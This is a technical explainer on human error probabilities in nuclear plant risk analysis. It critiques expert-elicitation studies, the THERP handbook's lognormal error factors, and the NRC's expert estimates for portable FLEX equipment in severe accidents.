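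Embrey and colleagues then tested the index on 21 tasks with known error rates. Eight judges (four reliability analysts, two people with nuclear operating experience and two human-factors specialists) rated the tasks on six factors. To save time, the judges gave one set of weights to each of three broad classes of task. The correlation between the index and log HEP was −0.47 (a higher index should go with a lower HEP). The researchers considered this no better than chance, although the usual test for 21 points gives about a 3% probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance. They suspected that they had put tasks in the wrong classes, so they weighted all factors equally, and the correlation strengthened to −0.60. When they also removed three tasks with poor descriptions, it reached −0.71.

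The final correlation of −0.71 means that the index accounted for about half of the variation in log HEP among the 18 remaining tasks. The researchers had good reasons for both changes, but they made them after seeing a disappointing result, so the correlation probably overstates the relationship. It also does not test the weights, because the analysis left them out. One task, omitting a soldered joint in a factory, had an HEP of 0.00005, about a hundredth of the next lowest group, and a single outlier can strongly affect a correlation.

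In a later field study, seven or eight judges assessed each of eight operator actions in accidents with damage to the reactor core. No HEPs were known for such actions, so the judges estimated the HEP for the worst credible conditions (index 0) and the best credible conditions (index 100), and the analysts used these estimates as anchors.

The published data for one action show how much depends on this step. Judge A's weights and ratings give an index of 80.1 and judge E's give 80.5, so they practically agree about the conditions. But judge A put the HEP at 0.05 in the worst conditions and 0.0005 in the best, while judge E put it at 0.01 and 0.00001. If log HEP is linear in the index, judge A's HEP is 0.0013, more than 30 times judge E's 0.00004. The group agreed on common anchors for this action but could not agree on them for three of the eight actions. The judges had considerable confidence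 in the results, but Embrey and colleagues could not verify them.

### The NRC's comparison of 1984

Comer and colleagues did the most thorough early comparison of methods, having the same experts use both direct estimation and paired comparison. The experts were 19 certified instructors for boiling water reactors, with an average of 11 years' experience as instructors or operators. They were chosen because they had watched many different operators handle simulated accidents. The instructors judged 35 tasks, of which 15 were control room duties involving whole plant systems and 20 were smaller actions like those in the THERP handbook. They did the paired comparisons first so that their direct estimates would not influence the comparisons. Direct estimates for all 35 tasks, with bounds, took each person about half an hour, which was enough time for about 100 paired comparisons, covering some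 15 tasks.

Individual instructors were highly consistent and seldom said that A was likelier than B, B than C, and C than A. Agreement between instructors was weaker:

| | Direct estimation | Paired comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 15 system tasks (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Agreement on the 20 smaller tasks (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with the handbook, smaller tasks | 0.68 | 0.57 or 0.40 |

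Comer and colleagues give both values in the last cell, in different places. They describe the agreement as highly significant, but significance here only rules out random ranking. With 19 instructors, a coefficient of 0.39 means that the average correlation between two instructors' rankings was about 0.36. Asking one instructor instead of another would often give a different order of tasks.

The two procedures agreed well, with correlations of 0.94 for the system tasks and 0.89 for the smaller ones, but the same people had judged the same tasks in both. Correlation also doesn't measure the general level of the numbers, so it would be just as high if every HEP from one procedure were ten times too large. The comparison with the handbook is limited for a different reason, since many of the THERP values also come from judgment.

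Only four of the tasks had HEPs from simulator studies. Comer and colleagues say that actual error frequencies were not available, so they could not establish whether the estimates predicted them. They still judged the estimates suitable for risk models and for a databank of human reliability, and recommended giving expert judgment strong consideration. They found little difference in quality between the two procedures and slightly favored direct estimation, which needs fewer experts and less of their time. The instructors, however, rated their paired comparisons as more accurate than their direct estimates, with averages of 2.1 and 3.1 on a scale from 1 (accurate) to 6 (inaccurate).

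### Why agreement is not accuracy

Seaver and Stillwell reviewed how well experts in other fields estimate probabilities. Weather forecasters were very good. When they said there was a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. Doctors and nurses also did well but tended to overestimate the likelihood of severe outcomes. Stock analysts and bankers did no better than random guessing.

Forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but an instructor who estimates the chance of a rare error gets almost no feedback. Suppose an instructor has watched crews attempt a task 200 times a year for 11 years. If the true HEP is 0.001, the instructor will have seen about two errors on average, with about a one in nine chance of having seen none. If it is 0.0001, the instructor has probably seen none. Memory alone therefore can't distinguish the two rates well. Seaver and Stillwell also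 warn that, with many ways of asking for probabilities, experts' answers hardly change from one very small probability to another.

Overconfidence makes the bounds too narrow. Psychologists have repeatedly found that when people give a range they are 90% sure of, the true value falls outside it much more than 10% of the time. Comer and colleagues also suspected that experts might simply set the bounds by multiplying and dividing their best estimate by a fixed number, such as ten, whatever the task.

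Anchoring is the tendency to stay near the first number one thinks of or sees, and is unrelated to the anchor tasks above. A printed scale or a worked example can supply that number, so experts in the 1984 study were told not to treat the ends of the scale as a guide. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, recommend asking about the extremes of the range before the middle, so that experts don't set the bounds too close to their best estimate.

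Errors that come from shared training are harder to correct. The 19 instructors worked for one company, which also employed two of the researchers, and Comer and colleagues call them a homogeneous group. If all the experts have learned the same rule of thumb, adding more of them helps little. Suppose one expert's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, so that the 90% range extends a factor of 6.1 in each direction. Averaging the estimates of six experts would reduce that factor to 2.1 if their mistakes were independent. If the mistakes had a correlation of 0.8, the factor would be 5.2, and even a thousand experts would only reduce it to 5.0. An analyst who treats those six experts as independent will report a range that is far too narrow.

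The obvious remedy is to choose experts with different backgrounds, and Winkler and colleagues list a range of viewpoints among their criteria for a panel. Choosing for variety can conflict with the need for experts who know the task. Winkler and colleagues describe an ocean chemist who joined a panel on nuclear waste and first had to learn the chemistry of the site's brine.

### Elicitation in groups

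Later methods had experts discuss their reasons before settling on a number. In ATHEANA, the NRC method included in the American simulator study, a facilitator brings together operators, trainers and risk analysts. The group writes down how a crew could do the wrong thing and which plant conditions would make it seem reasonable. It then estimates how likely those conditions are and how likely the error is if they occur. In an invented example, a crew would fail 1% of the time when the instruments are clear and 50% of the time when they are misleading, which happens in 5% of cases. The HEP is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.035, and misleading instruments account for more than two thirds of it.

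The method ties phrases to numbers to help people who are not used to probabilities, such as "unlikely" to 1 in 100 and "extremely unlikely" to 1 in 1,000. Each expert then gives a best estimate and a range and explains the reasoning, and the group works towards one distribution. The phrases make answers easier to compare, but they can also pull experts' estimates towards the listed numbers.

Discussion lets experts correct each other's misunderstandings of the task, but it also lets a senior or talkative member sway the group. Winkler and colleagues describe a compromise in which experts first answer alone, then see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They also advise asking only about things that somebody could observe, at least in principle, and describing them so fully that a clairvoyant could answer without asking for more information. "How many of 100 licensed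 crews would start the pump within ten minutes?" comes much closer to meeting this standard than "How reliable is the crew?"

The NRC has continued to use expert panels. In 2017 it published a version of IDHEAS, developed with EPRI, that covers accidents starting at full power. Experts estimated the HEPs at the ends of its decision trees, using a process taken from earthquake hazard studies. In that process, experts evaluate the evidence together and try to represent the whole range of defensible views instead of forcing a consensus. The NRC has also used a panel to estimate HEPs for tasks involving portable emergency equipment.

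These procedures record the reasons for each number so that a reviewer can challenge those reasons. There is little evidence that the procedures make the numbers more accurate, and the American simulator study had too few teams to show whether they do.

### Scoring the experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for a set of questions whose answers the analyst knows. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest. A statistical test measures how far the expert's results are from that pattern, and the score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

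Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first, the true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 into the four intervals, which gives a score of about 0.83. The second is overconfident, and the true values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten lie outside this expert's range, so the score is only about 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody gets a high weight by giving very wide ones. Experts who score below a chosen minimum get no weight. In this example, nearly all the weight would go to the first expert.

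Analysts have used Cooke's method in many kinds of risk study but hardly at all for human error probabilities, partly because it needs questions that have known answers and are close to the subject. Seaver and Stillwell note that weather forecasters lose their skill outside their own field, so questions about pump failures might not identify who is good at estimating operator error. Embrey and colleagues could not find 21 realistic tasks with known HEPs from the nuclear and process industries, so they filled the gaps with laboratory experiments. The Halden results would provide better questions, such as how many of 14 crews missed a time limit, but there are few such results, and people who work in the field may already know them.

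### Adding a few observations

Bayesian analysis can combine a panel's judgment with a small number of observed trials. It uses the same formula as Nelson and colleagues, but the prior is the panel's HEP, and its weight is the number of trials the judgment counts as.

Suppose a panel puts the HEP for lowering the reactor's pressure after an ordinary tube rupture at 0.005. At Halden, one of 14 crews failed to do this in time. If the analyst gives the panel's judgment the same weight as 10 trials, the combined HEP is 0.044. With a weight of 100 trials it is 0.013, and with 1,000 it is 0.006.

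Analysts usually derive the equivalent number of trials from the width of the panel's range, so overconfident experts, whose ranges are too narrow, get too much influence over the result. Cooke's scores could in principle correct this, but they require test questions with known answers, and suitable ones are lacking for HEPs. A cautious analyst can widen the range or show the result for several weights.

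Bayesian updating has a longer record in human reliability analysis than Cooke's scoring. The German estimates from plant events and the method that Nelson and colleagues applied to SACADA both use it, though neither starts from a panel's judgment. To test Bayesian updating on a panel's HEPs, researchers would have to record those HEPs first, update them with the results of some crews, and check whether the updated values predict other crews' failures better than the panel's HEPs or the failure counts alone. With HEPs near 1 in 1,000, that would again take thousands of runs.

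## Why do error probabilities carry lognormal distributions and error factors?

Risk analysts often give a human error probability (HEP) a lognormal distribution because Swain and Guttmann assumed in their handbook that the error rates of skilled workers follow one. The error factors, which set the width of the distributions, come mostly from judgment. The width changes the average HEP, which determines the calculated risk.

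### The arithmetic

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm has a normal one. This suits numbers that vary by factors instead of by fixed amounts, since a value more than three times the median is exactly as likely as a value less than a third of it. With a median m and an error factor EF, the 95th percentile is m × EF and the 5th is m / EF. On a normal curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is

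σ = ln(EF) / 1.645

The curve has a long tail towards high values, which pulls the mean above the median:

mean = m × exp(σ² / 2)

For a median of 0.003, these formulas give:

| Error factor | σ | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean | Mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.0015 | 0.006 | 0.0033 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.0037 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.0006 | 0.015 | 0.0048 | 1.61 |
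| 10 | 1.40 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.0080 | 2.66 |

A risk model needs the mean, because the expected frequency of an accident is the frequency of the initiating event times the expected HEP. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the crew's HEP has a median of 0.003 with an error factor of 10. The expected frequency of a break followed by a crew failure is 8 per million years. An analyst who reads the median as a mean gets 3 per million years. An analyst who instead takes a mean of 0.008 for a median and attaches an error factor of 10 gets a mean of 0.021, which is too high by about the same factor. With an error factor of 3, either mistake changes the result by a factor of only 1.25.

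The median can also be mistaken for the mean in expert elicitation, because a geometric mean of experts' answers estimates the median of a lognormal distribution, not its mean. In the example from Comer and colleagues, the five estimates have a geometric mean of 0.0023 but an ordinary mean of 0.0039.

### Where the shape came from

Swain and Guttmann began by asking how much better the best workers are than the worst. The psychologist David Wechsler had compared people's output in many kinds of work. He left out the top and bottom 0.1% of each group and divided the highest remaining score by the lowest. The ratio was generally between 3 and 5, but usually closer to 2 in factory work. Among 120 operators of an automatic lathe, for example, it was 2.04.

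Wechsler measured how much people produced and warned that errors alone were likely to give misleading ranges. L. W. Rook of Sandia therefore looked at six months of defect records from a large plant that made electronic and electromechanical components. He expected a weapons factory to retrain or remove workers who made many defects and promote those who made few, which would narrow the range. He found a ratio of about 2 for each of several types of defect. Swain and Guttmann had used such ratios with a roughly normal curve to estimate the extremes of performance in weapons work.

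They preferred the lognormal for nuclear plants because most skilled workers there have low error rates and a few have much higher ones. Experimenters make their tasks hard, so error rates in experiments spread fairly evenly around the average. Swain had found lognormal patterns in data on simple tasks and patterns closer to normal in data on complicated ones. A British study of responses to a simulated alarm in a nuclear plant also found a lognormal distribution, and Jens Rasmussen's group found similar results in Danish research reactors. But the British study measured response times, which are weak evidence about error rates. Krois and Haas later found no apparent relationship between the two in the Oak Ridge experiments.

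Swain and Guttmann assumed that the 95th percentile of workers' HEPs was four times the 5th. This ratio corresponds to an error factor of 2 and gives their standard deviation of 0.42. They called the parameters "of course, speculative" and said the curves would be "merely suggestive" until someone collected more data from nuclear plants.

The assumed range was already wider than the evidence supported. Wechsler's ratios covered all but 0.2% of the workers, while Swain and Guttmann applied their ratio of 4 to the middle 90%. That gives a σ of 0.42 and a ratio of 13 to 14 for Wechsler's larger group. If the ratio of 4 had covered that larger group, σ would have been 0.22 and the error factor about 1.4. Some widening was reasonable because plant work is more varied than assembling radio tubes, but neither Wechsler's nor Rook's data determined how much.

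### How judgment widened the bounds

Even an error factor of 2 allowed only for differences between workers. Swain and Guttmann also had to allow for mistakes in their own HEPs, for the variety of plant work, and for unknowns such as the design of a particular plant and the way its managers ran it. They widened the bounds until they felt confident that the true HEPs lay inside, and offered general rules for entries without their own bounds:

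| Task or HEP in the 1980 draft | Divide by, for the lower bound | Multiply by, for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| HEP below 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| HEP from 0.001 to 0.01 | 3 | 3 |
| HEP above 0.01 | 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Step-by-step task when the reactor or turbine might trip | 5 | 10 |
| Task that needs continual response to changing indications, in routine conditions | 10 | 10 |

The smallest HEPs get the widest bounds because they describe rare events, about which the authors knew least. One way to judge an error factor is to ask how many observed errors would leave an analyst equally uncertain. For a rare error, a factor of 3 corresponds to two or three observed errors, and a factor of 10 to less than one.

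Some of the bounds do not fit a lognormal distribution around the tabulated HEP. For joining a connector badly, the draft gives 0.01 with bounds of 0.005 and 0.05, so the lower bound is half the HEP and the upper bound is five times the HEP. A lognormal distribution with those two percentiles has a median of 0.016 and a mean of 0.020. If an analyst keeps 0.01 as the median and uses an error factor of 5, the mean is 0.016 and the lower bound is 0.002. The draft doesn't specify which distribution to use, and advises readers with better information about a task to use their own.

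### Does the shape matter?

Swain and Guttmann argued that the choice of distribution hardly affects the result of a reliability analysis. For WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study, W. E. Vesely had drawn human failure probabilities at random from several kinds of distribution and found no material difference in how often safety systems would be unavailable. Mills and Hatfield, who timed people on realistic tasks in 1974, also found that assuming the wrong distribution caused only small errors. Swain and Guttmann suggested that no single human error has much effect in a well-designed system, which offers many chances to correct a mistake. They allowed that a very different distribution, such as an exponential one, might change the result.

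The choice between a lognormal and a normal distribution matters little when the 5th and 95th percentiles are close together and more when they are far apart. If both distributions have percentiles of 0.001 and 0.009, the lognormal mean is 0.0037 and the normal mean is 0.005. With percentiles of 0.0003 and 0.03, which correspond to an error factor of 10, the means are 0.008 and 0.015, and almost 5% of the normal distribution lies below zero.

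The width has a larger effect. Wong, Higgins and colleagues (1990), in *Risk Sensitivity to Human Error in the LaSalle PRA*, moved all the HEPs in the risk model of an American boiling water reactor across their estimated ranges. The calculated frequency of core melt varied by a factor of 35, from 1/3.5 of its normal value to ten times that value. They had no conclusive data for setting the ranges, so they made them large and described the extreme results as hypothetical. Moving every HEP together also exaggerates the effect unless all the estimates share the same error, because overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel.

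### Variation and ignorance in one number

An HEP can be uncertain in two ways. Crews and situations differ, so one crew may fail more often than another. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty, or variability. There is also epistemic uncertainty, because nobody knows the true values, even for an average crew in an average situation. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but it only helps analysts describe variability more accurately.

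An extreme example shows the difference. Suppose half of all crews have an HEP of 0.001 for a task and the other half have an HEP of 0.1. Or suppose all crews have the same HEP, and analysts think it is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1. Either way, the next crew has about a 0.05 chance of failing. But if 100 different crews each try the task once, the first case will produce about five failures, while the second will produce either about ten or almost none. Training the weaker crews would help in the first case. In the second, no crews are weaker, and analysts could tell from the 100 attempts which HEP is right.

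The handbook's bounds cover both kinds of uncertainty. Bell and Swain describe them as roughly the 5th to 95th percentiles of the HEPs expected for an action "under all possible scenarios", which seems to describe variation between situations. They also say that the bounds are not statistical confidence limits, and that their width allows for the uncertainty that remains after an analyst has chosen the right entry.

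If Swain and Guttmann's assumption about workers is right, we can separate the variance due to differences between workers from the rest. When independent lognormal factors multiply, their σ² values add. An entry with an error factor of 10 has a σ² of 1.96, and differences between workers, with an error factor of 2, account for 0.18 of it. The remaining 1.78 corresponds to an error factor of 9, so about 90% of the variance comes from ignorance or differences between situations. For an entry with an error factor of 3, differences between workers account for about 40% of the variance. Wong and colleagues likewise concluded that much of the range of their HEPs came from uncertainty in the analysis rather than from human variability, and recommended improving the analysis.

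The distinction also affects calculations. Suppose an accident requires two technicians to make the same kind of error independently, and each HEP has a median m of 0.003 and an error factor of 10. If the width of the distribution represents differences between technicians whom the plant assigned at random, the chance that both fail is the product of the means, 0.008 × 0.008, or 64 in a million. If it represents ignorance of one value that applies to both, an HEP that is too low for one is too low for the other. The chance that both fail is then the mean of the squared HEP, m² × exp(2σ²), or about 450 in a million, which is seven times higher. The analyst cannot tell from the error factor alone which calculation is right.

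### Probabilities above 1

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The 95th percentile is the median times the error factor, so it exceeds 1 when that product does. A median HEP of 0.25 with an error factor of 5 has a 95th percentile of 1.25, and about 8% of the distribution lies above 1. With a median of 0.5 and an error factor of 10, even the mean is 1.33. High HEPs like these are common in risk models because THERP's rule for high dependence never gives a value below 0.5.

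Swain and Guttmann capped upper bounds at 0.999 and used a special rule for some tables, such as the one for noticing an abnormal display during an hourly check. Under this rule, an HEP below 0.5 has a lower bound of a fifth of the HEP and an upper bound of twice the HEP. Above 0.5, they applied the same factors to the chance of success, so doubling that chance gives the HEP's lower bound and dividing it by five gives the upper bound. An HEP of 0.9 therefore gets bounds of 0.8 and 0.98. The rule keeps the bounds below 1, but both bounds drop as the HEP passes 0.5. An HEP of 0.49 gets bounds of about 0.10 and 0.98, while an HEP of 0.51 gets about 0.02 and 0.90.

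The beta distribution avoids the problem because it covers only values from 0 to 1. SPAR-H, the simplified descendant of THERP, uses it. According to the NRC, a 2003 review of the method outlined an approach to uncertainty based on this distribution. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 3 has a mean of 0.25, a 5th percentile of 0.017 and a 95th percentile of 0.63. An analyst can also update it easily with observed trials, as the Halden organizers did to get their reference ranges. *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities* includes a case study that revised SPAR-H's HEPs with data from Halden. It also notes that human reliability analysts had not adopted Bayesian methods, although other parts of risk assessment used them widely.

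### Estimating the width from data

Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, asked how wide the distributions would be if they came from data instead of judgment. They focused on small, highly automated reactors, for which little human performance data exists. IDHEAS-ECA, an NRC method that draws on the IDHEAS-DATA collection, requires analysts to consider uncertainty, but Radziszewski and Sakurahara found that its guidance concentrates on whether crews have enough time and does not thoroughly quantify the uncertainty in errors of thinking.

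They tested their approach on a simplified model with two base HEPs and two weights for bad conditions. The model calculates the probability that at least one of the two base errors occurs and multiplies it by 1 + (first weight − 1) + (second weight − 1). If the base HEPs are 0.02 and 0.03 and the weights are 1 and 3, the result is 0.049 × 3, or about 0.15. The result can exceed 1 if the base HEPs and weights are high.

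Each base HEP has three levels of severity and each weight has five. Radziszewski and Sakurahara made up 21 rows of data that resemble IDHEAS-DATA in form and quantity. Each row gives a number of errors and trials, such as 2 in 100 or 6 in 24, with fewer rows for harsher conditions. The prior makes every base HEP between 0 and 1 equally likely, except that a harsher level must have a higher HEP. It treats weights between 1 and 5 in the same way, except that the weight for normal conditions is always 1. Bayesian updating then gives a distribution for each base HEP, each weight and the final HEP.

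In three example cases, the 95th percentile of the human error probability was between 1.9 and 3.6 times the 5th. Radziszewski and Sakurahara judge these ratios to be comparable to the typical error factors of other inputs to risk models, or at least not much larger. They say the ratio can reach 5 to 10 when a condition has fewer than three rows of data.

The comparison mixes error factors with ratios of the 95th percentile to the 5th. For a lognormal distribution, that ratio is the square of the error factor. Ratios of 1.9 and 3.6 therefore correspond to error factors of only about 1.4 and 1.9, and ratios of 5 and 10 to about 2.2 and 3.2. These HEPs are less uncertain than the comparison suggests, and even the sparse cases have error factors close to the 3 that Swain and Guttmann chose for ordinary tasks.

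The ranges are narrow partly because of the assumptions. The widest of the three distributions came from a case in which one weight had no data, so its range was the assumed one. A weight that is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 5 has a 5th percentile of 1.2 and a 95th of 4.8, a ratio of 4. If the upper limit had been 20, the ratio would have been almost 10. Real effects can exceed 5. In the icing experiment that Xing and Chang cite, pilots missed the sign 7.5 times as often when they were also handling messages.

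The model also assumes that everyone working under the same conditions has the same HEP, so it leaves out differences between crews. It assumes, too, that the analyst has identified the conditions correctly and that results from one kind of work apply to another. At Halden, teams analyzing the same event gave HEPs up to 100 times apart, a much wider spread than any of these ratios. Radziszewski and Sakurahara call their results preliminary and are applying the method to the full IDHEAS-ECA model and the real data. Their analysis also ranks the inputs by how much each adds to the uncertainty, which would show where new trials would narrow the range most.

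## What supports the numbers for severe accidents?

Little besides expert judgment supports the numbers for severe accidents. Such accidents are too rare to provide useful error counts, and operators seldom practise them on simulators. The most detailed judgments come from six experts whom the NRC asked how often workers would fail to use portable emergency equipment correctly. *Applying HRA to FLEX* (Xing, Kichline and colleagues, 2020) reports that the panel estimated the chance of the whole strategy failing at about one half. For two of the decisions involved, the experts' estimates differed by a factor of more than 200.

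### How the work changes

In a severe accident, damage to the reactor core has begun. A beyond-design-basis event is more extreme than the safety systems were designed to handle, but it need not damage the core. For example, a plant that loses all its normal and emergency power for a day can still avoid a severe accident if workers keep the core covered with water.

A Level 1 PRA ends when core damage begins, and a Level 2 PRA follows the accident from there to a release of radioactive material. Analysts designed most HRA methods for Level 1. Boring, StGermain and colleagues, in *Applicability of Simplified Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Severe Accidents*, list what changes after core damage. The plant is degraded and hazardous, instruments may be unavailable, and control moves from the control room to the technical support center, an emergency team of managers and engineers.

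An emergency procedure prescribes steps, so an analyst can count a missed step as an error. Severe accident guidelines leave more choices to the team, because nobody can predict exactly what will be damaged. If the team chooses one of two permitted ways to add water and it turns out badly, it is unclear whether anyone made an error, and an HEP requires a definition of failure.

Much of the work also takes place outdoors. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare to cope indefinitely without their permanent power supplies. The plants bought portable pumps and diesel generators and wrote guidelines for using them, a strategy known as FLEX. Workers have to tow the equipment into place, lay cables and hoses, and keep everything running, possibly in the dark and in floodwater. Just refilling a water tank can take a day.

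### Where the usual evidence stops

Simulator records cover control room crews trying to prevent core damage. Even the hardest Halden scenarios required crews to start feed-and-bleed cooling in time. A replica control room also can't show whether a worker could connect a hose while standing in three feet of water.

Records from running plants are no better, because no plant routinely uses FLEX equipment in real events. The THERP handbook gives HEPs for routine and early accident tasks, and a single value for extreme stress that came from military research. The IDHEAS-DATA tables by Xing and colleagues cover poor visibility, physical effort and portable tools, but they contain only weights, so an analyst still needs a base HEP.

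FLEX training could supply counts, but the NRC team decided against waiting for them. Plants held the training only every few years, and no system existed for recording the results. The team estimated that collecting enough data would take years, and that asking experts would be quicker and cheaper.

### One occasion at Fukushima

The tsunami of March 2011 cut off nearly all power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. To protect the containment, the sealed structure around a reactor, workers had to release steam and gas through valves that they could no longer open in the usual way. Xing and colleagues describe a crew that needed an air compressor to open a venting valve remotely. Nobody had anticipated this need, and finding a compressor delayed the venting significantly. They do not name the plant, but the description matches unit 1 at Fukushima.

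If late venting counts as a failure, that unit had one failure in one opportunity, and the 95% interval for the HEP runs from 2.5% to 100%. If only never venting counts, it had no failures in one opportunity, and the interval runs from zero to 97.5%. Adding the other two reactors would hardly narrow either interval, because the same tsunami, site and managers affected all three. Analysts also study this accident because it went badly, which biases any rate they estimate from it.

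The accident is more useful as evidence of how people can fail. An analyst who divided venting into steps beforehand would probably have listed opening the valve but not searching the site for a compressor. The site superintendent's planning suffered because he feared that another tsunami would damage the seawater pumps. Analysts can use events like these to decide what to include in a scenario, but not to estimate how often the scenario will happen.

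### Default values and stretched methods

The simplest way to handle an unmeasured action is to assign it a failure probability of 1. Many HRA methods, including the version of SPAR-H that the NRC used, assumed that FLEX actions were not feasible, so plants received no credit for them in risk models.

Like the handbook's pessimistic values, this default can mislead a plant that is choosing between improvements. Suppose, with invented figures, that a long blackout happens once in 100,000 years and that only FLEX can then prevent core damage. With an HEP of 1, the model gives ten core-damage accidents per million years however well the plant trains its workers, so it shows no benefit from training. An HEP of 0.5 would give five accidents per million years, and an HEP of 0.05 would give one every two million years.

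The FLEX panel used a different default for two actions it felt unable to estimate, clearing debris after a flood and reconnecting equipment when power returns. For both, it recommended a uniform distribution, in which every HEP from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The mean of 0.5 is not based on any information about the task.

Other analysts extend ordinary methods to severe accidents. *Application of SPAR-H Method in Level 2 PSA-HRA*, by Liu, He and colleagues, applies SPAR-H to actions in severe accident guidelines and concentrates on how to set its eight performance influencing factors. SPAR-H starts from an HEP of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. If bad conditions raise the HEP for an action to 0.1, the multiplier of 100 determines the result, and the analyst has to justify it for conditions that the method's developers did not have in mind. EPRI reviewed what was known about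 including FLEX in risk models and identified HRA and data as the areas that needed more research.

### The FLEX panel

Three of the six experts worked for the NRC and three for the industry. Together they knew about risk analysis, plant maintenance and the audits of FLEX. They met in five teleconferences and one workshop, and finished in 2018. For each task, every expert gave a best estimate and a 1st and a 99th percentile. They then defended their estimates to the others and could revise them.

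The panel worked with two scenarios. In the first, the grid fails on a sunny day while one of the plant's two emergency diesel generators is disassembled for maintenance. The other generator runs for a while, then also fails. In the second scenario, a flood cuts off the grid and both generators. Workers have to move equipment in the cold and dark, through water up to three feet deep in places, and nobody relieves them for 8 to 12 hours.

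Both scenarios assume that workers have enough time for every action and that no second person checks the work. The pump estimates also assume that water still covers the core, so they apply to beyond-design-basis conditions before a severe accident. After core damage, workers might face high radiation, which neither scenario includes.

One action is declaring an extended loss of power. The crew should do this if power has not returned within an hour and they don't expect it within four, because the plant's batteries last only about four hours. In the next action, a worker opens 18 circuit breakers to disconnect equipment and make the batteries last longer. Missing one breaker counts as a failure. The justifications include the objection that opening 17 of the 18 would save much of the power.

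The table shows the averages of the six best estimates:

| Task | Sunny day | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to use the portable generator | 0.052 | Part of the declaration |
| Move the generator into place | 0.057 | 0.14 |
| Connect it | 0.088 | 0.16 |
| Operate it | 0.052 | 0.12 |
| Decide to use the portable pump | 0.055 | Part of the declaration |
| Move the pump into place | 0.058 | 0.12 |
| Connect it | 0.078 | 0.13 |
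| Start and operate it | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Decide to refill the tank from another source | 0.057 | 0.06 |
| Refill the tank | 0.046 | 0.14 |
| Declare an extended loss of power | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Open the 18 breakers | 0.063 | 0.08 |

Xing and colleagues put these HEPs at about ten times most of those for well-trained control room actions. The experts attributed the difference mainly to training. Plants trained workers on FLEX every two to four years, outside the formal program for operators, and some workers never handled the equipment. Some experts would have given FLEX no credit until that changed, while others said that formal training would cut their HEPs about tenfold.

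The experts thought crews would hesitate most over the declaration. Disconnecting equipment can ruin some of it and makes it harder to repair the failed generator, so a crew may wait until the last minute, hoping that power returns. Several experts thought a flood would make the decision easier, because anyone who opened a door could see that the power wouldn't be back soon.

The two averages for the declaration, 0.31 and 0.19, probably support this less than they seem to, because the second appears to be a mistake. The six estimates for the flood are 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.29. Four of the six experts thought the flood made failure less likely, and two thought it made it more likely.

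### How firm is the figure of one half?

The experts also estimated directly how likely the whole strategy was to fail. Their answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, with a reported average of 0.51. The NRC team got 0.55 by combining the HEPs for the declaration, the breakers, the generator and the pump, and took the closeness of the two figures as a sign that the estimates were reasonable.

The figure of 0.55 does not follow from the table in any obvious way. If the tasks are independent and failing any of them defeats the strategy, the HEPs combine to about 0.61 on the sunny day and 0.69 in the flood. These figures would be lower if failures tended to occur together, for example because the same untrained crew does several tasks. Even an exact match would be weak evidence, because the same six people supplied both the HEPs and the 0.55.

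These figures exclude the chance of running out of time, which the team left for a separate calculation. If there is a 20% chance that moving the pump in the flood takes longer than the time available, the HEP for that task rises from 0.12 to 1 − 0.88 × 0.8, or about 0.30.

The averages also hide how much the experts disagreed. Xing and colleagues describe differences of up to a factor of ten, but their appendix shows much larger ones. These are the estimates for deciding to use the pump on the sunny day:

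| Expert | 1st percentile | Best estimate | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| F | 0.0035 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.10 |

Expert E was almost certain that the HEP was below 0.01, and expert B was almost certain that it was above 0.17. They may have been answering different questions. Expert B thought it would be wrong to connect the pump to the reactor circuit or the steam generators while a diesel generator was still working, which is more an objection to the plan than an estimate of how likely an error was.

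The team averaged each column separately, which gives a range of 0.034 to 0.10. Four of the six best estimates lie outside that range. Giving each expert's whole distribution equal weight would have produced a range of about 0.0002 to 0.25, if those distributions were roughly lognormal. The top of that range is more than 1,000 times the bottom, compared with about three times for the team's range.

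Xing and colleagues never asked the experts for the shape of their distributions, because the experts felt they had too little experience with FLEX to give one. The team calls this "a fundamental flaw" in the elicitation. They also skipped a pilot session, and the peer reviewers did not write a final report. A repeat could follow the NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), which did not change the FLEX numbers.

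The panel's HEPs then became a benchmark for IDHEAS-ECA, which the NRC developed partly to cover FLEX. In *Applying HRA to FLEX*, the second volume of the same report, Cooper and Franklin (2020) applied the method to scenarios at specific plants. Their team visited two plants and took account of improvements in FLEX programs up to 2019. Any agreement between the two volumes is only partly independent, because the first helped to set up the method used in the second.

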